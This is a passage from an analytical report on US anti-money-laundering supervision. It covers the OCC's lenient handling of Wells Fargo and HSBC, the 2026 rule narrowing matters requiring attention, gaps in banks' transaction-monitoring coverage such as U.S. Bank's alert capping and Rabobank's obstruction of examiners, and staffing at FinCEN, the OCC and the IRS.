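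- Wells Fargo had argued that a bank fails to maintain a program only if the program's design is unreasonable or fundamentally flawed. In February she called this a gross misinterpretation of the law, because a bank would then not have to carry out its program. In April one of her reasons for leniency was that the law did not require an effective program.
- The April version cited four older letters that contained favorable findings, but these were about businesses that the 2004 examination had not covered.

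The lawyer said her supervisor and Stipano had suggested revisions. The deputy chief counsel had also written on a draft that it needed more balance, because the facts as she presented them suggested a violation.

Two days later a senior official told the review committee what the OCC had decided, without asking for the committee's advice. On April 26 the OCC sent Wells Fargo a private notice under Part 30 of its regulations, which required the bank to submit a plan for fixing its program. The OCC had not consulted the examiners on the final decision.

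### The OCC's defense

OCC officials told the auditors that Wells Fargo's deficiencies were not "systemic", but did not define the word. They also pointed out that the bank filed more suspicious activity reports than any other bank the OCC supervised. This is weak evidence of a good program, because a very large bank can file more reports than its peers and still miss a lot of suspicious activity. The officials ultimately called the decision a "judgment call", and had never written down their reasons for it.

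John Dugan, who became Comptroller after these events, made a better case. He argued that senior officials must be free to disagree with examiners, or there would be no point in having several levels of review. He also said a fair agency listens to a bank before punishing it. The inspector general accepted both points but found no convincing reason for overruling the examiners in this case.

Dugan also argued that the OCC had chosen between two serious measures. The private notice required the bank to start spending money on repairs at once, and the OCC could issue an enforceable order if the bank broke its plan. He thought the notice would lead to nearly the same repairs as a cease and desist order. The OCC later told the auditors that Wells Fargo had made significant progress, so the notice may have been a good way to fix the program. But if the two measures were nearly equivalent for the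 bank, the main difference was publicity. Other banks could learn from a public order what the OCC would not tolerate, but the notice was supposed to be confidential. The OCC had told FinCEN in December that it was considering an order, but even FinCEN learned the outcome from a news article in June.

Kovacevich's visit may not have changed the decision. He had also complained to Williams in November, and she and her colleagues still backed formal action two weeks later. But the auditors called the February meeting the apparent turning point, and the main new material after it concerned how the OCC had communicated, not whether the bank's program worked.

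The OCC was generally willing to use enforcement orders, and had issued 25 cease and desist orders over BSA violations between January 2004 and the audit. That record makes its treatment of Wells Fargo harder to explain, and it gave banks that had received orders a reason to feel unfairly treated.

### Why a mandatory duty did not bind

The OCC has a legal duty to issue an order when a bank's AML program fails. Its officials decided that the duty did not apply to Wells Fargo because the bank's deficiencies did not amount to a program violation, and they never claimed a right to ignore the duty when it did apply.

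The law required the OCC to issue a public order if it found a violation, but left it to decide whether a violation had occurred. Officials who thought an order would be too harsh could avoid one only by concluding that there was no violation, so their view of the right remedy could influence their reading of the facts. The two Wells Fargo memoranda are consistent with this, though they don't prove that it happened. A milder mandatory response might have made it easier for the OCC to admit that the bank's program had failed.

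Hardly anyone outside the agency can correct a lenient finding. A bank can fight an order in a hearing and then in court, but it has no reason to complain that the OCC did not issue one. The public usually doesn't know that the OCC considered an order. In this case the public found out because an anonymous OCC employee gave internal memoranda to members of Congress, American Banker reported.

### What counts as an uncorrected problem?

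In November 2004, while the OCC was deliberating over Wells Fargo, it issued guidance on when an AML program warranted an enforcement order. One example was a bank with a continuing history of deficiencies, even if the new ones were "dissimilar to those cited in the past". An examiner reviewing a bank like HSBC, where faults kept appearing in different businesses, could have used that example to argue that the faults together warranted an order.

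The federal banking agencies took a narrower view in their joint statement of July 2007. They said they would ordinarily not issue a mandatory order for an uncorrected problem unless the later deficiencies were substantially the same as those they had already reported. A bank could also avoid a mandatory order by making acceptable progress on repairs that take longer than one examination cycle, such as replacing a computer system.

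Each limit is sensible on its own, since a bank that has updated its training should not automatically get an order when examiners then find a different fault in its controls, and large software projects take years. But together they help a bank that fixes each fault only where examiners found it, as HSBC did, or that always has a new system on the way, as TD Bank did. The agencies kept the same basic approach when they updated the statement in August 2020, and added that isolated or technical violations generally would not lead to an enforcement action.

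The OCC also changed its internal procedures after the Wells Fargo decision. In December 2005 it published a six-stage process for AML cases, in which specialists review the evidence, the bank responds to draft findings and the review committee considers the case before the senior deputy comptroller decides. The OCC said it could depart from this process in unusual circumstances. It also agreed to record the basis for its final decisions, but Dugan refused to keep detailed minutes of committee meetings because he thought they would discourage candor. Even with this process in place, OCC examiners at HSBC sought orders in 2007 and 2008 and failed to get them.

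### How long can a bank leave a warning unanswered?

The OCC's 2001 general enforcement policy presumed formal action against a bank that had ignored earlier efforts to correct serious problems or had been unable to respond to those efforts. Staff were supposed to make this decision regardless of the bank's financial condition or how cooperative its managers had been. The policy was strict on paper, and it was in force throughout the Wells Fargo case and the early years at HSBC.

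After the HSBC hearing, the OCC paid more attention to its warnings. In 2014 it issued common guidance on how examiners should write, follow up and close matters requiring attention (MRAs). In May 2023 it added a policy on banks with persistent weaknesses to its enforcement manual. The policy said the OCC could limit such a bank's growth, activities or dividends, restrictions that a bank can't treat as a one-time expense. The OCC's 2024 order against TD Bank used measures of this kind.

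The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023 drew attention to the same problem outside AML. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 open criticisms of Silicon Valley Bank when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. GAO reported in March 2024 that the Federal Reserve's escalation procedures were often unclear and lacked measurable criteria for when examiners should recommend enforcement. It recommended adding such criteria. GAO also repeated an older suggestion that Congress require regulators to act on early signs of trouble other than falling capital.

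A measurable trigger, such as an MRA that remains open for two years, would help with part of the problem at the four banks by making it harder for officials to leave a case undecided. But they could still extend a deadline or close an MRA too early, and at Wells Fargo they did make a decision.

The OCC has since given its staff more discretion. Its August 2026 enforcement manual, which replaced the 2023 version, has no separate section on persistent weaknesses. The OCC now tells staff that escalation "may be appropriate" when a bank has not corrected certain MRAs on time. It also tells them to consider managers' willingness to fix problems, and says that an enforcement action may be unnecessary if managers have already begun reasonable and prompt repairs. In its 2001 policy, the OCC had told staff to disregard past cooperation.

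### What the August 2026 rule changed

The OCC and FDIC rule that narrowed the grounds for MRAs also defines, for the first time in a regulation, an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is one of the legal grounds for a cease and desist order. It therefore governs both ends of the escalation chain. The Federal Register text and the OCC's manuals together create four kinds of finding:

| Finding | Test | What the bank must do |
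|---|---|---|
| Unsafe or unsound practice | Imprudent, and has caused or is likely to cause material financial harm or a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund | Correct it, possibly under an order |
| MRA | Imprudent, and has caused or could reasonably be expected to cause such harm or risk; or an actual violation of banking law | Correct it and report to the board |
| Other violation | A violation that does not lead to an MRA or enforcement action | Correct it if the agency requires this |
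| Supervisory observation | A weakness below the MRA standard | Nothing |

The agencies chose "likely" as the standard for unsafe practices and a lower standard for MRAs, so that examiners can issue a warning before they could justify an order. They declined to attach a percentage to either standard. Financial harm means losses or other damage to a bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. The OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a bulletin summarizing the rule, confirms that damage to a bank's reputation does not count unless it affects its finances.

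The rule applies to AML findings, but they do not always have to meet its financial test. The agencies list AML laws among the "banking-related" laws whose violation can justify an MRA without any financial harm. The agencies can also still issue orders over violations of law, and according to the OCC's manual, an order remains mandatory in certain BSA cases.

Before examiners can warn a bank about an AML weakness that is not yet a violation, they must show that the weakness could reasonably be expected to cause material financial harm. This test is hard to apply to money laundering because laundered money usually earns a bank fees, and the main financial harm comes from penalties if the government discovers the failure and decides to punish it. An examiner would therefore have to predict enforcement to justify a warning that is supposed to come before it.

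Several details also make it easier for a weakness to persist. One commenter asked the agencies to let examiners turn an observation into an MRA if a bank repeatedly ignored it. The agencies refused because they want banks to decide for themselves how to improve their practices unless an MRA or an order requires a change. Failing to correct an MRA does not by itself count as an unsafe practice. According to Crowell & Moring, OCC examiners must now close an MRA once they have validated the bank's repair, without waiting to see whether it lasts. If the problem returns, the OCC counts it as a repeat only if examiners closed the earlier MRA within the previous three years.

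### Would fewer warnings have helped at HSBC?

Supporters of the rule argue that examiners had given banks too many criticisms about paperwork. One commenter told the agencies that a high percentage of findings concerned nonfinancial risks and that bank employees were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. Another objected that MRAs had moved policymaking out of public rules and into private letters. The OCC expects fewer MRAs to save the 986 institutions it supervises more than $100 million a year, an average of about $100,000 each. Supporters also argue that directors will take each issue more seriously if examiners raise fewer of them.

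The HSBC case gives this argument some support. The bank's executives had little reason to treat any one of 83 MRAs as an emergency. A shorter list with the pouch business at the top might have got more attention.

But the OCC could still tell the serious criticisms from the trivial ones. Its examiners picked out two businesses and asked for orders, but their superiors did not issue them. Cutting the 83 MRAs to ten would not have made those superiors more willing to act. At Wells Fargo, too, the senior officials knew exactly which findings the examiners considered serious.

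Critics of the rule warned that examiners would have to wait until harm was near, and that banks could weaken their controls to increase profits. The agencies conceded in their analysis that examiners might discover risks later under the narrower standard, but thought this unlikely because examiners would focus on the most important risks.

For AML, the HSBC case supports the critics more than the agencies. An examiner in 2007 would have struggled to show that unreviewed traveler's checks threatened the earnings of such a large bank. Unless examiners had called the problems violations, many of the 83 MRAs would probably have become observations, which the bank could have ignored. This might have made little immediate difference, since HSBC did not repair its program under the MRAs either. But examiners may not track how a bank responds to an observation, so the OCC would have had less documentation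 when it finally decided to build a case.

The change could also weaken the duty to issue an order, because a bank's failure to address an observation for years would presumably not trigger the duty.

The rule could still lead to earlier orders if it changes how examiners classify AML problems. Crowell & Moring expects some examiners to cite violations where they used to describe poor risk management. At HSBC, examiners would have cited the bank for inadequate internal controls, perhaps as early as 2005, and the OCC would have had to consider whether the whole program had failed. But the OCC has to be willing to make such findings, and it rarely was in the HSBC years. The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank sympathetic to the rule's aims, cautioned that little may change unless the agencies change their supervisors' culture.

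## Why did examiners not see how much went unmonitored?

Examiners can escalate only the problems they know about. The OCC criticized AML controls at TD Bank and HSBC for years, apparently without knowing how much the banks left unmonitored. Its examiners had no figure for monitoring coverage, the share of a bank's transactions that its detection system screens. The documents they usually collect from a bank do not include this figure.

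### From a payment to a report

The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) publishes the regulators' joint examination manual. The chapter on suspicious activity, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, covers the software that large banks use to monitor accounts. In outline, monitoring works like this:

1. The bank's systems for wires, checks, cash and other products each send a copy of their transactions, called a data feed, to the monitoring software.
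2. The bank gives each customer a risk score and can apply stricter rules to customers with high scores.
3. The software compares transactions with its rules, with the customer's past activity or with the activity of similar customers. A rule might look for cash deposits of about $3,000 that add up to $30,000 within 15 days.
4. When activity crosses a rule's threshold, the software produces an alert.
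5. An analyst reads the alert and the customer's file, then closes the alert or sends it on for investigation.
6. The bank decides whether to file a SAR, which it generally must do if it suspects that transactions totaling at least $5,000 involve money laundering.

Transactions can drop out of monitoring at one step without anyone noticing at later steps. A bank may never connect a product to its monitoring software, or may disconnect it, as TD Bank did with domestic ACH payments. It may exempt whole countries, as HSBC did, or a class of customers. It may set thresholds to generate only as many alerts as its analysts can handle. Analysts may close alerts they have barely read.

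A bank can sensibly leave some transactions unmonitored. It gains little by screening its own fee entries, for example, and the FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. Low coverage is therefore not a violation in itself, but a bank should know what its coverage is and be able to justify it.

### How a bank can truthfully report 100%

Take an invented bank that handles 10 million payments a month:

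| Stage | Number a month |
|---|---|
| Payments the bank handles | 10,000,000 |
| Payments on products connected to the software | 4,000,000 |
| Payments left after exemptions for "low-risk" countries and customers | 2,000,000 |
| Alerts at the thresholds the bank's specialists recommended | 5,000 |
| Alerts at the higher thresholds the bank chose to suit its staff | 1,000 |
| Alerts that analysts review | 1,000 |

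The bank tells its examiners that it reviews 100% of its alerts and has no backlog. This is true, but it screens only 20% of its payments, and its analysts see only a fifth of the alerts its own specialists wanted them to see.

Now suppose the bank connects every product and drops the exemptions. If the added payments are about as suspicious as the rest, it will get 5,000 alerts a month even at the higher thresholds. The same analysts can review only 1,000, so the share reviewed falls to 20% and the backlog grows by 4,000 a month. The bank's monitoring has improved, but its statistics look far worse. A manager judged on those statistics has a reason to leave the products unconnected.

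### What examiners look at

The bank supplies most of the documents that examiners use to plan an examination. The OCC (2025) lists the bank's risk assessment, the data it reports and its independent testing, along with past findings and communications from law enforcement.

A bank's policy describes what it means to monitor, and its alert statistics count only what the software flagged, so neither shows how much went unmonitored. An audit report could show this, but only if the auditors measured it, and they may not have. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program* lists the completeness and accuracy of a bank's systems among the things independent testing may cover, but no regulation specifies how a bank must design the test. According to FFIEC's *Scoping and Planning*, examiners can do less testing of their own if they judge the bank's testing adequate.

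Individual files don't show how much of a bank's activity is monitored either, if examiners choose them from the alerts. The FFIEC tells examiners to follow an alert through the bank's entire process. This is a good way to check the analysts' work, but every alert comes from a transaction that the software received.

Examiners have a better chance of finding a gap when they sample customer accounts. They get two or three months of statements showing all of a customer's transactions, look for unusual activity and check whether the software detected it. This works only if the sample includes a suspicious customer who used an unmonitored product. If one account in 1,000 belongs to such a customer, a random sample of 50 accounts has about a 5% chance of including one. Examiners improve the odds by concentrating on riskier accounts, but that doesn't help with a gap that mostly affects ordinary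 customers.

A simpler test would be to pick one payment from each product, suspicious or not, and ask the bank to find it in the monitoring software. At TD Bank, checking a single random domestic ACH payment this way would almost certainly have exposed the gap.

The manual addresses coverage only by category. Examiners must identify the types of customers, products and services that the software covers, and determine whether the reports used for manual monitoring capture all the areas that pose a risk. They must also check that the bank does not set the volume of alerts solely to suit its existing staffing levels. None of the 25 steps in the procedures for suspicious activity requires them to compare the volume the bank monitors with the volume it handles. A bank that monitors 2% of its ACH payments can therefore list ACH as a product it covers.

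### Tests that would reveal the gap

The most direct test is reconciliation. For a given month, an examiner compares the number and value of transactions in the monitoring software, product by product, with the totals in the bank's general ledger, its master set of accounts. At the invented bank, the software would show 2 million and the ledger 10 million. The ledger would be hard to falsify because it has to balance and outside auditors check it. Payment networks also keep their own totals. The Federal Reserve operates a large wire network and one of the ACH networks, so for some products the government already has a figure that did not come from the bank.

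The totals will never match exactly, because of timing, reversed payments and deliberate exemptions. The bank would have to explain the difference, and timing can't explain a difference of 80%.

Reconciliation shows whether transactions reach the software but not whether its rules flag the right ones. To test a threshold, investigators can sample activity that fell just below it and review the sample as if the software had flagged it. If hardly any of the sample leads to a SAR, the threshold is probably low enough.

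The remaining test is independent validation, in which someone who neither built nor runs the software checks that its data are complete and its rules work as the bank claims. New York State's Part 504 rule requires something close to this. *Understanding the New DFS Part 504 Regulations* (Recor, 2021) explains that the rule calls for end-to-end testing of the monitoring program before and after a bank installs it, including data mapping, which means checking that the right records arrive in the right place. The rule covers institutions that New York supervises, so it does not bind national banks.

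Federal regulators have moved in the other direction. In April 2026 they replaced their guidance on how banks should manage the risk of faulty models and withdrew a 2021 statement on models used for AML (OCC, 2026). The new guidance sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it, according to Independent Banker's *Agencies issue revised model risk management guidance* (2026). It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC described as novel and rapidly evolving, so it does not cover how a bank should validate an AI agent that reviews alerts. FFIEC still directs examiners to determine whether a bank has had its monitoring software independently validated, but they probably have less to cite when a bank has not done this.

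### How U.S. Bank fitted its alerts to its staff

U.S. Bank, the country's fifth-largest bank at the time, ran one of these tests for years and then stopped because it disliked the results. Its parent, U.S. Bancorp, admitted this to the Department of Justice in February 2018.

The bank's software, which it began using in 2004, scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer. The bank reviewed a fixed number of alerts rather than everything above a certain score. That number was 1,500 a month in 2004 and only 500 by 2009, although the bank had grown. The bank also ran 22 separate rules and capped the alerts from the six that produced the most. For some wire rules, employees picked which alerts to investigate. In June 2013 the wire report flagged more than 57,000 customers, possibly with some duplicates, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100 of them, or under 0.2%.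 The bank had only 32 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion.

From at least 2007 the bank sampled alerts just below its thresholds. By October 2009 investigators had reviewed 47 of these, and 17 had led to SARs. (The AML officer's memo put this share at 26%, but 17 of 47 is 36%.) By late 2011 the share leading to SARs was between 30% and 80% for the four rules the bank tested. Employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank did not have enough investigators to handle the extra alerts.

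The bank ended the testing in April 2012. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the real reason, partly because the OCC could ask to see them. He wrote instead that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the threshold anyway, though the bank's own small sample had put that share at less than half.

After a new AML officer at U.S. Bank ordered an end to the fixed number of alerts, the bank switched in February 2013 to a score threshold chosen to produce about 500 alerts a month. The monthly total then ranged from 380 to 610. A constant number of alerts had been a clue that Wachovia was capping them, but an examiner looking for that clue at U.S. Bank in 2013 would have seen what looked like natural variation.

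The bank's software also did not monitor Western Union transfers for people who had no account there. In 2012 its branches handled 1.1 million Western Union transfers worth $582 million, about half of them for such people. Managers had known about this gap before they launched the service, but the bank kept accepting these transfers until July 2014.

The OCC had some evidence of the problem. During reviews in 2008 and 2010, the bank gave it documents with monthly alert targets and the results of the below-threshold tests. The examiner responsible for AML repeatedly warned bank officials not to set monitoring levels to match their staffing. Officials did not disclose that they were doing so, even when the OCC asked how they managed alerts. But the test results alone gave the OCC a good reason to ask why the thresholds were so high.

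The OCC also recommended an independent validation of the software in 2008, and told the bank in 2010 that the validation it had done was not independent. As late as 2013, the employee who managed the software was writing the validation himself. He asked a colleague to sign it, assuring him that by signing he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The employee thought a proper review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars.

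In February 2014 a new OCC examiner, who had previously worked at the bank, found evidence that it was restricting the alerts it investigated. The examiner may have known where to look, which is a point in favor of letting people move between banks and regulators. The OCC then took months to get straight answers, and it issued a consent order in October 2015.

The bank later reanalyzed the six months before it fixed these practices, which produced 24,179 more alerts and 2,121 SARs covering about $719 million. That is roughly one SAR for every 11 alerts, a much lower rate than in the below-threshold tests, probably because those tests sampled the most suspicious of the unreviewed alerts. U.S. Bancorp and the bank paid $613 million in penalties, according to a client note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *U.S. Bancorp Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement and Related Resolutions* (2018). Part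 of this was for failing to report a customer who ran an illegal payday-lending business.

### How Rabobank misled its examiners

Rabobank, a Dutch banking group, owned a national bank in California with at least 100 branches, some of them near the Mexican border. The OCC put this bank under a memorandum of understanding in 2006 and a formal agreement in 2008, both over AML. In September 2009 the OCC told the bank it would lift the agreement. Employees who monitored transactions said little had changed in the meantime, according to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018).

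The bank's alert statistics could have looked excellent even though many alerts got little scrutiny. The bank kept a "Verified List" of customers whose alerts needed no further review, even if their activity had changed since the bank verified them. The list had fewer than ten names before the OCC lifted the agreement and more than 1,000 by 2012. For parts of 2011, three analysts handled about 2,300 alerts a month, which left them about 13 minutes for each one if they did nothing else. Their manager set a daily quota that he knew was too high for proper reviews.

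The OCC began a full AML examination in November 2012. The next month the bank hired the consulting firm Crowe Horwath to assess its AML program, and the firm found serious deficiencies. In February 2013 the OCC sent the bank a draft letter with similar findings and warned that it was considering a cease and desist order, which would have endangered a planned merger.

On March 21, after a tip from inside the bank, an OCC examiner asked for Crowe's assessment. The acting chief compliance officer replied the next day that Crowe "did not complete an assessment". When the examiner asked for anything the bank had received, even a partial draft, the bank sent a seven-page proposal that contained none of Crowe's criticisms. It handed over the draft report on April 18, four weeks after the first request, and only because a more senior OCC official had called the chief executive.

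Examiners had already found the main problems, so the report the bank withheld would have confirmed their findings. But few examiners would have known to ask for it without the tip. In February 2018 the bank pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the examination. It forfeited about $369 million, the value of the suspicious transactions it had reported late or not at all.

The individuals fared better, and the Justice Department charged none of them over the obstruction. The bank's former general counsel accepted a ban from banking and a $50,000 penalty, according to RegReport's *OCC, citing efforts to conceal BSA deficiencies, prohibits former general counsel* (2019). The acting compliance chief, a former OCC examiner, maintained that she had honestly passed on what other officers told her. An administrative law judge recommended a ban and a $30,000 penalty, but the Comptroller "reluctantly"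 dismissed the case in 2023. He found in the OCC's *Final Decision Terminating Enforcement Action* that the judge had wrongly resolved disputed facts without a hearing, and that the case had taken too long to send back. He added that the dismissal did not vindicate her.

### Mistakes, neglect and deception

The remedy in these cases depends on why the bank's monitoring was incomplete. Wachovia's failure to write the code for monitoring scanned checks looks like a mistake. Regular reconciliation would catch such a gap. Regulators should be lenient with a bank that finds one itself and reports it promptly, because harsh penalties would discourage banks from looking.

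Better information does little good when managers already know about the gap. U.S. Bank's AML officer warned in writing in December 2009 and again in April 2010 that his staff was "dangerously thin". Several months later the bank hired two investigators. A regulator facing this kind of neglect needs to set deadlines and make delay more expensive than fixing the problem.

If the bank is lying, examiners need evidence that does not pass through the people they are examining, such as payment-network totals, interviews with junior staff or reports that consultants send directly to the regulator. After the U.S. Bank case, the Federal Reserve (2018) required U.S. Bancorp to adopt procedures for giving examiners complete answers. Those procedures should reduce careless answers, but a dishonest manager could get around them.

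A bank can also move from one of these to another. U.S. Bank first capped its number of alerts in 2004 on the advice of the software's vendor, which may have been an honest mistake. By 2005 the bank acknowledged in its own documents that staffing increasingly determined the limits, and by 2012 an employee was keeping the real reasons out of the minutes. Examiners could have corrected the problem most easily at the start, before anyone had much to hide.

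### Should regulators test the data themselves?

A regulator could also copy a bank's payment data and run its own tests. The OCC says it is entitled to "prompt, unrestricted access" to a national bank's records of any type. Its examiners already download SARs and reports of large cash transactions from the government's database, but these cover only what banks chose or remembered to report. There is no known public example from 2025 or 2026 of a US regulator using AI or other software to test a bank's complete payment data for money laundering.

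One objection is cost. TD Bank alone handled about 7 million transactions a day on average. Every bank stores its data differently, so an agency would need engineers to make the records comparable and investigators to follow up on the results. AI could reduce this work, but people would still have to be accountable for the conclusions. A bank could also treat the regulator's screening as a substitute for its own, and blame the regulator for whatever both missed.

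The privacy objection is more serious. Payment records show where people work, which doctors they see and what causes they support, and nearly all the people in them have done nothing wrong. A government archive of these records would attract hackers and interest other agencies, and a later Congress could give those agencies access.

Both objections apply mainly to copying the data in bulk, which regulators don't need to do to measure coverage. Reconciliation requires only monthly totals for each product, without customers' names, and the bank can produce them on its own computers while an examiner watches. Below-threshold testing requires names, but only for a few dozen customers at a time, and examiners already read customer files like these. A regulator would need the full records only to look for launderers itself, a job the law gives to banks.

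## Which agency was responsible, and did it have enough staff?

US law requires each bank to look for launderers among its own customers, but a launderer can spread money across several firms, and no single agency supervises them all. Supervision is split among at least seven federal bodies and the states. Two of those bodies, the OCC and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), have lost a large share of their staff since 2024.

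### Who does what

| Agency | Whom it examines for AML | What it can do about a failure |
|---|---|---|
| FinCEN | Few firms directly | Writes the rules and can fine any firm they cover |
| OCC | National banks, federal savings associations and some branches of foreign banks | Criticisms, orders and fines under banking law |
| Federal Reserve | State-chartered banks that have joined the Federal Reserve System | The same |
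| FDIC | Other state-chartered banks | The same |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions | The same |
| IRS | Money transmitters, check cashers, casinos and other non-banks | Sends a letter, or refers the case to FinCEN or to criminal investigators |
| States | The banks they charter and the money transmitters they license | Varies by state |
| Justice Department | Nobody | Prosecutes crimes |

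The bank regulators and FinCEN act under different laws, so a bank can pay penalties to both for the same failure, as Wachovia and TD Bank did. FinCEN used to fine firms rarely. GAO counted 11 such cases from 2000 to 2005.

The states were slow to start examining for BSA compliance. In 2004, about a third of state banking departments told GAO that they did not do so. By November 2005, 45 departments said they did, and 36 had signed agreements with FinCEN by March 2006.

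### Following one payment

Suppose a drug trafficker's courier in Houston has $10,000 in cash to send to Mexico. He splits it among four grocery stores, each an agent for a different money transmitter. One transmitter combines his $2,500 with hundreds of other customers' payments and sends the total, $300,000, from its account at a small state-chartered bank. That bank has no office in Mexico, so it sends the money through its correspondent account at a large national bank, which pays a bank in Mexico City.

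IRS and Texas examiners can both read the transmitter's records, which show the courier's name and his $2,500 payment. Neither would learn of his other three payments without examining the other three transmitters and comparing the files. The FDIC and the state examine the small bank, where the records show a $300,000 wire from a money transmitter but probably not the names of the people whose money it was. OCC examiners at the large bank have even less information, because the wire came from another bank and looks like thousands of others that day. The Federal Reserve oversees the large bank's holding company and focuses mainly on how the whole group manages its risks.

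FinCEN could connect the four payments only if the transmitters reported them. Each payment is far below the $10,000 that triggers a cash report, and a clerk who has met the courier only once may not suspect anything.

Criminal investigators start with a crime, such as the drug flights in the Wachovia case, and follow the money from firm to firm, regardless of who supervises those firms. This is probably one reason investigators have so often found a bank's failures before its examiners did. They also depend on what firms report. The IRS (2026) said its criminal investigators searched BSA filings in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025.

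### The 2004 agreement to tell FinCEN

FinCEN is responsible for how the whole system works, but the bank regulators do most of the examining, so FinCEN needs them to pass on what they find. In September 2004, two months after the Senate hearing on Riggs, FinCEN and the federal bank regulators signed a memorandum of understanding on sharing information. The regulators agreed to send FinCEN quarterly figures on the number of BSA examinations they had done and violations of each type they had cited, and to notify it of "significant BSA violations or deficiencies" at particular banks. In return, FinCEN would send them analyses of trends across the agencies.

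The agencies chose the phrase "violations or deficiencies" because they knew they used different words for the same problems. This was sensible, but GAO found many key terms still undefined in the regulators' guidance. Whether FinCEN heard about a bank's problems therefore depended on how seriously the bank's regulator took them. The OCC treated dozens of faults at HSBC as separate weaknesses and cited no pillar violation, so it could have concluded for years that it had little to report.

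Evidence on how well the agreement worked is limited. It worked badly in the best-documented case, Wells Fargo, where FinCEN had to learn the outcome from a news article.

The quarterly figures were more promising. GAO reported in 2006 that the regulators had improved their data systems and were analyzing the violations they recorded, but had not yet discussed with FinCEN whether the data indicated a need for more guidance. That discussion could have been valuable because the OCC cited pillar violations at a small fraction of the other agencies' rates. If the quarterly figures separated out those violations, FinCEN could have noticed this long before the Senate published the comparison in 2012.

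FinCEN has also had trouble with the agreements under which it gives agencies access to the reports that firms file. Treasury's inspector general found in 2026 that FinCEN had not complied with several requirements for managing this data, and many of the problems concerned those agreements, FedScoop reported.

### Examiners who could only send letters

The IRS is responsible for the grocery stores in the Houston example. It has examined non-banks for BSA compliance since December 1992, when the Treasury delegated the job to it, but FinCEN kept the power to impose civil penalties.

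The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed the arrangement for fiscal years 2014 to 2016 in *The Internal Revenue Service's Bank Secrecy Act Program Has Minimal Impact* (2018). The IRS completed 23,043 examinations of non-banks in that period. Its database showed 1,169 more, and the IRS could not explain the difference. TIGTA took a random sample of 140 examinations and found 383 violations across 105 of them. In each of the 105 cases, the business got a letter listing its violations but was not fined.

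FinCEN can fine a firm up to $500 for each negligent violation, and up to $50,000 more for a pattern of them. It imposed no such fines in the three years. The IRS found the violations but had no power to fine anyone, and its internal standards told examiners not to refer minor or isolated violations to FinCEN. The auditors found that the IRS had made no referrals for negligence. Two examiners told them that repeat reviews of this kind were a "waste of time".

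Many firms kept breaking the rules. Of the 105 businesses with violations, 43 had been reviewed before, and 41 of those (95%) had violations that time too. These figures show that a letter often fails, but 95% is not the failure rate, because the auditors started from businesses with new violations and so left out any firm that fixed its problems after an earlier letter.

TIGTA also compared the program's cost with the penalties it produced:

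| Fiscal years 2014–2016 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Estimated labor cost of the whole program | $96.9 million |
| Part of that cost for examining non-banks | $84.1 million |
| FinCEN penalties for willful violations | $29.0 million |
| FinCEN penalties for negligent violations | $0 |
| IRS penalties for failing to report large cash payments to ordinary businesses | $10.3 million |

This comparison is weaker evidence than the repeat violations, because an AML program is meant to change what firms do, not to pay for itself, and a very successful one might collect almost nothing. The cost per case is more revealing. An examination of a non-bank cost about $3,650 in labor, and three out of four cases ended in a letter. Fines of $500 per violation would have averaged about $1,800 for each business in the sample that had violations. That amount is trivial for a bank but might matter to a small check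 casher.

The IRS also completed 8,313 examinations of money transmitters' agents, such as grocery stores, but only 204 of the companies that run the agent networks. A single company can have thousands of agents and sets the rules for all of them, so examining its headquarters can presumably correct more than examining one store. Over the three years, the IRS examined eight virtual currency businesses.

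TIGTA recommended that the IRS either work with FinCEN on who should impose penalties or move its staff to more productive work. The IRS declined to seek the power to impose penalties, which it said was outside its purview and which FinCEN intended to keep. FinCEN's managers argued that having one agency impose all penalties kept them consistent across the many agencies that examine for it. That argument was reasonable for large fines, but small violations consistently went unpenalized.

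FinCEN still refers businesses to the IRS for examination. In 2025 it used data analysis to identify more than 100 money-services businesses along the southwest border and referred dozens of them to the IRS, according to FinCEN's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. It also issued six notices of investigation and more than 50 letters.

### How many people do the work?

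| Fiscal year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinCEN staff | 271 | 259 | 273 (funded) | 314 (requested) |
| FinCEN appropriation | $190 million | $190 million | $185 million | $210 million (requested) |
| OCC staff | 3,618 | 3,482 | 2,767 (estimate) | 2,754 (estimate) |
| OCC spending | $1.30 billion | $1.30 billion | $1.20 billion (estimate) | $1.15 billion (estimate) |
| IRS examination and collection staff | 27,217 | 19,612 | 17,517 (January) | – |

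FinCEN is very small for an agency in charge of a national anti-money-laundering system. Firms sent it nearly 29 million Bank Secrecy Act filings in fiscal 2025, about 112,000 for each employee. It does not have enough staff to examine the country's banks itself.

Congress raised FinCEN's appropriation by half between 2021 and 2022, from $127 million to $190 million, but its staff fell from 271 in 2021 to 259 in 2025. It expected to carry about $98 million in unspent funds into 2026. FinCEN wants to add 42 posts in 2027 but lists none of them as examiners. Twenty are for reducing the burden of BSA rules while keeping the focus on major security risks, and ten are for new rules on stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. The other 12 are for AI and data analysis, work on child trafficking, and staff to be placed with law enforcement agencies.

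The OCC has ten times as many people, but its supervision staff is due to fall by about a fifth, from 3,090 in 2025 to 2,455 in 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. An earlier plan would have cut more, leaving the OCC with 2,571 people in total. In September 2025 it supervised 961 banks and savings associations, plus 49 branches and agencies of foreign banks, which together held about $16.7 trillion. The planned cut would therefore raise the assets per supervision employee from about $5.4 billion to about $6.8 billion.

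The OCC had enough money to avoid these cuts. It is funded by bank fees rather than appropriations, and it ended fiscal 2025 with about $1.76 billion unspent, more than it spends in a year. It lists reducing regulatory burden as its first priority, and it has dropped some fixed examination requirements for community banks. In principle, this change could free examiners for the largest banks, where the worst AML failures occurred. That is hard to check because the OCC's budget does not show how many staff work on AML, and none of its five published performance measures tracks AML.

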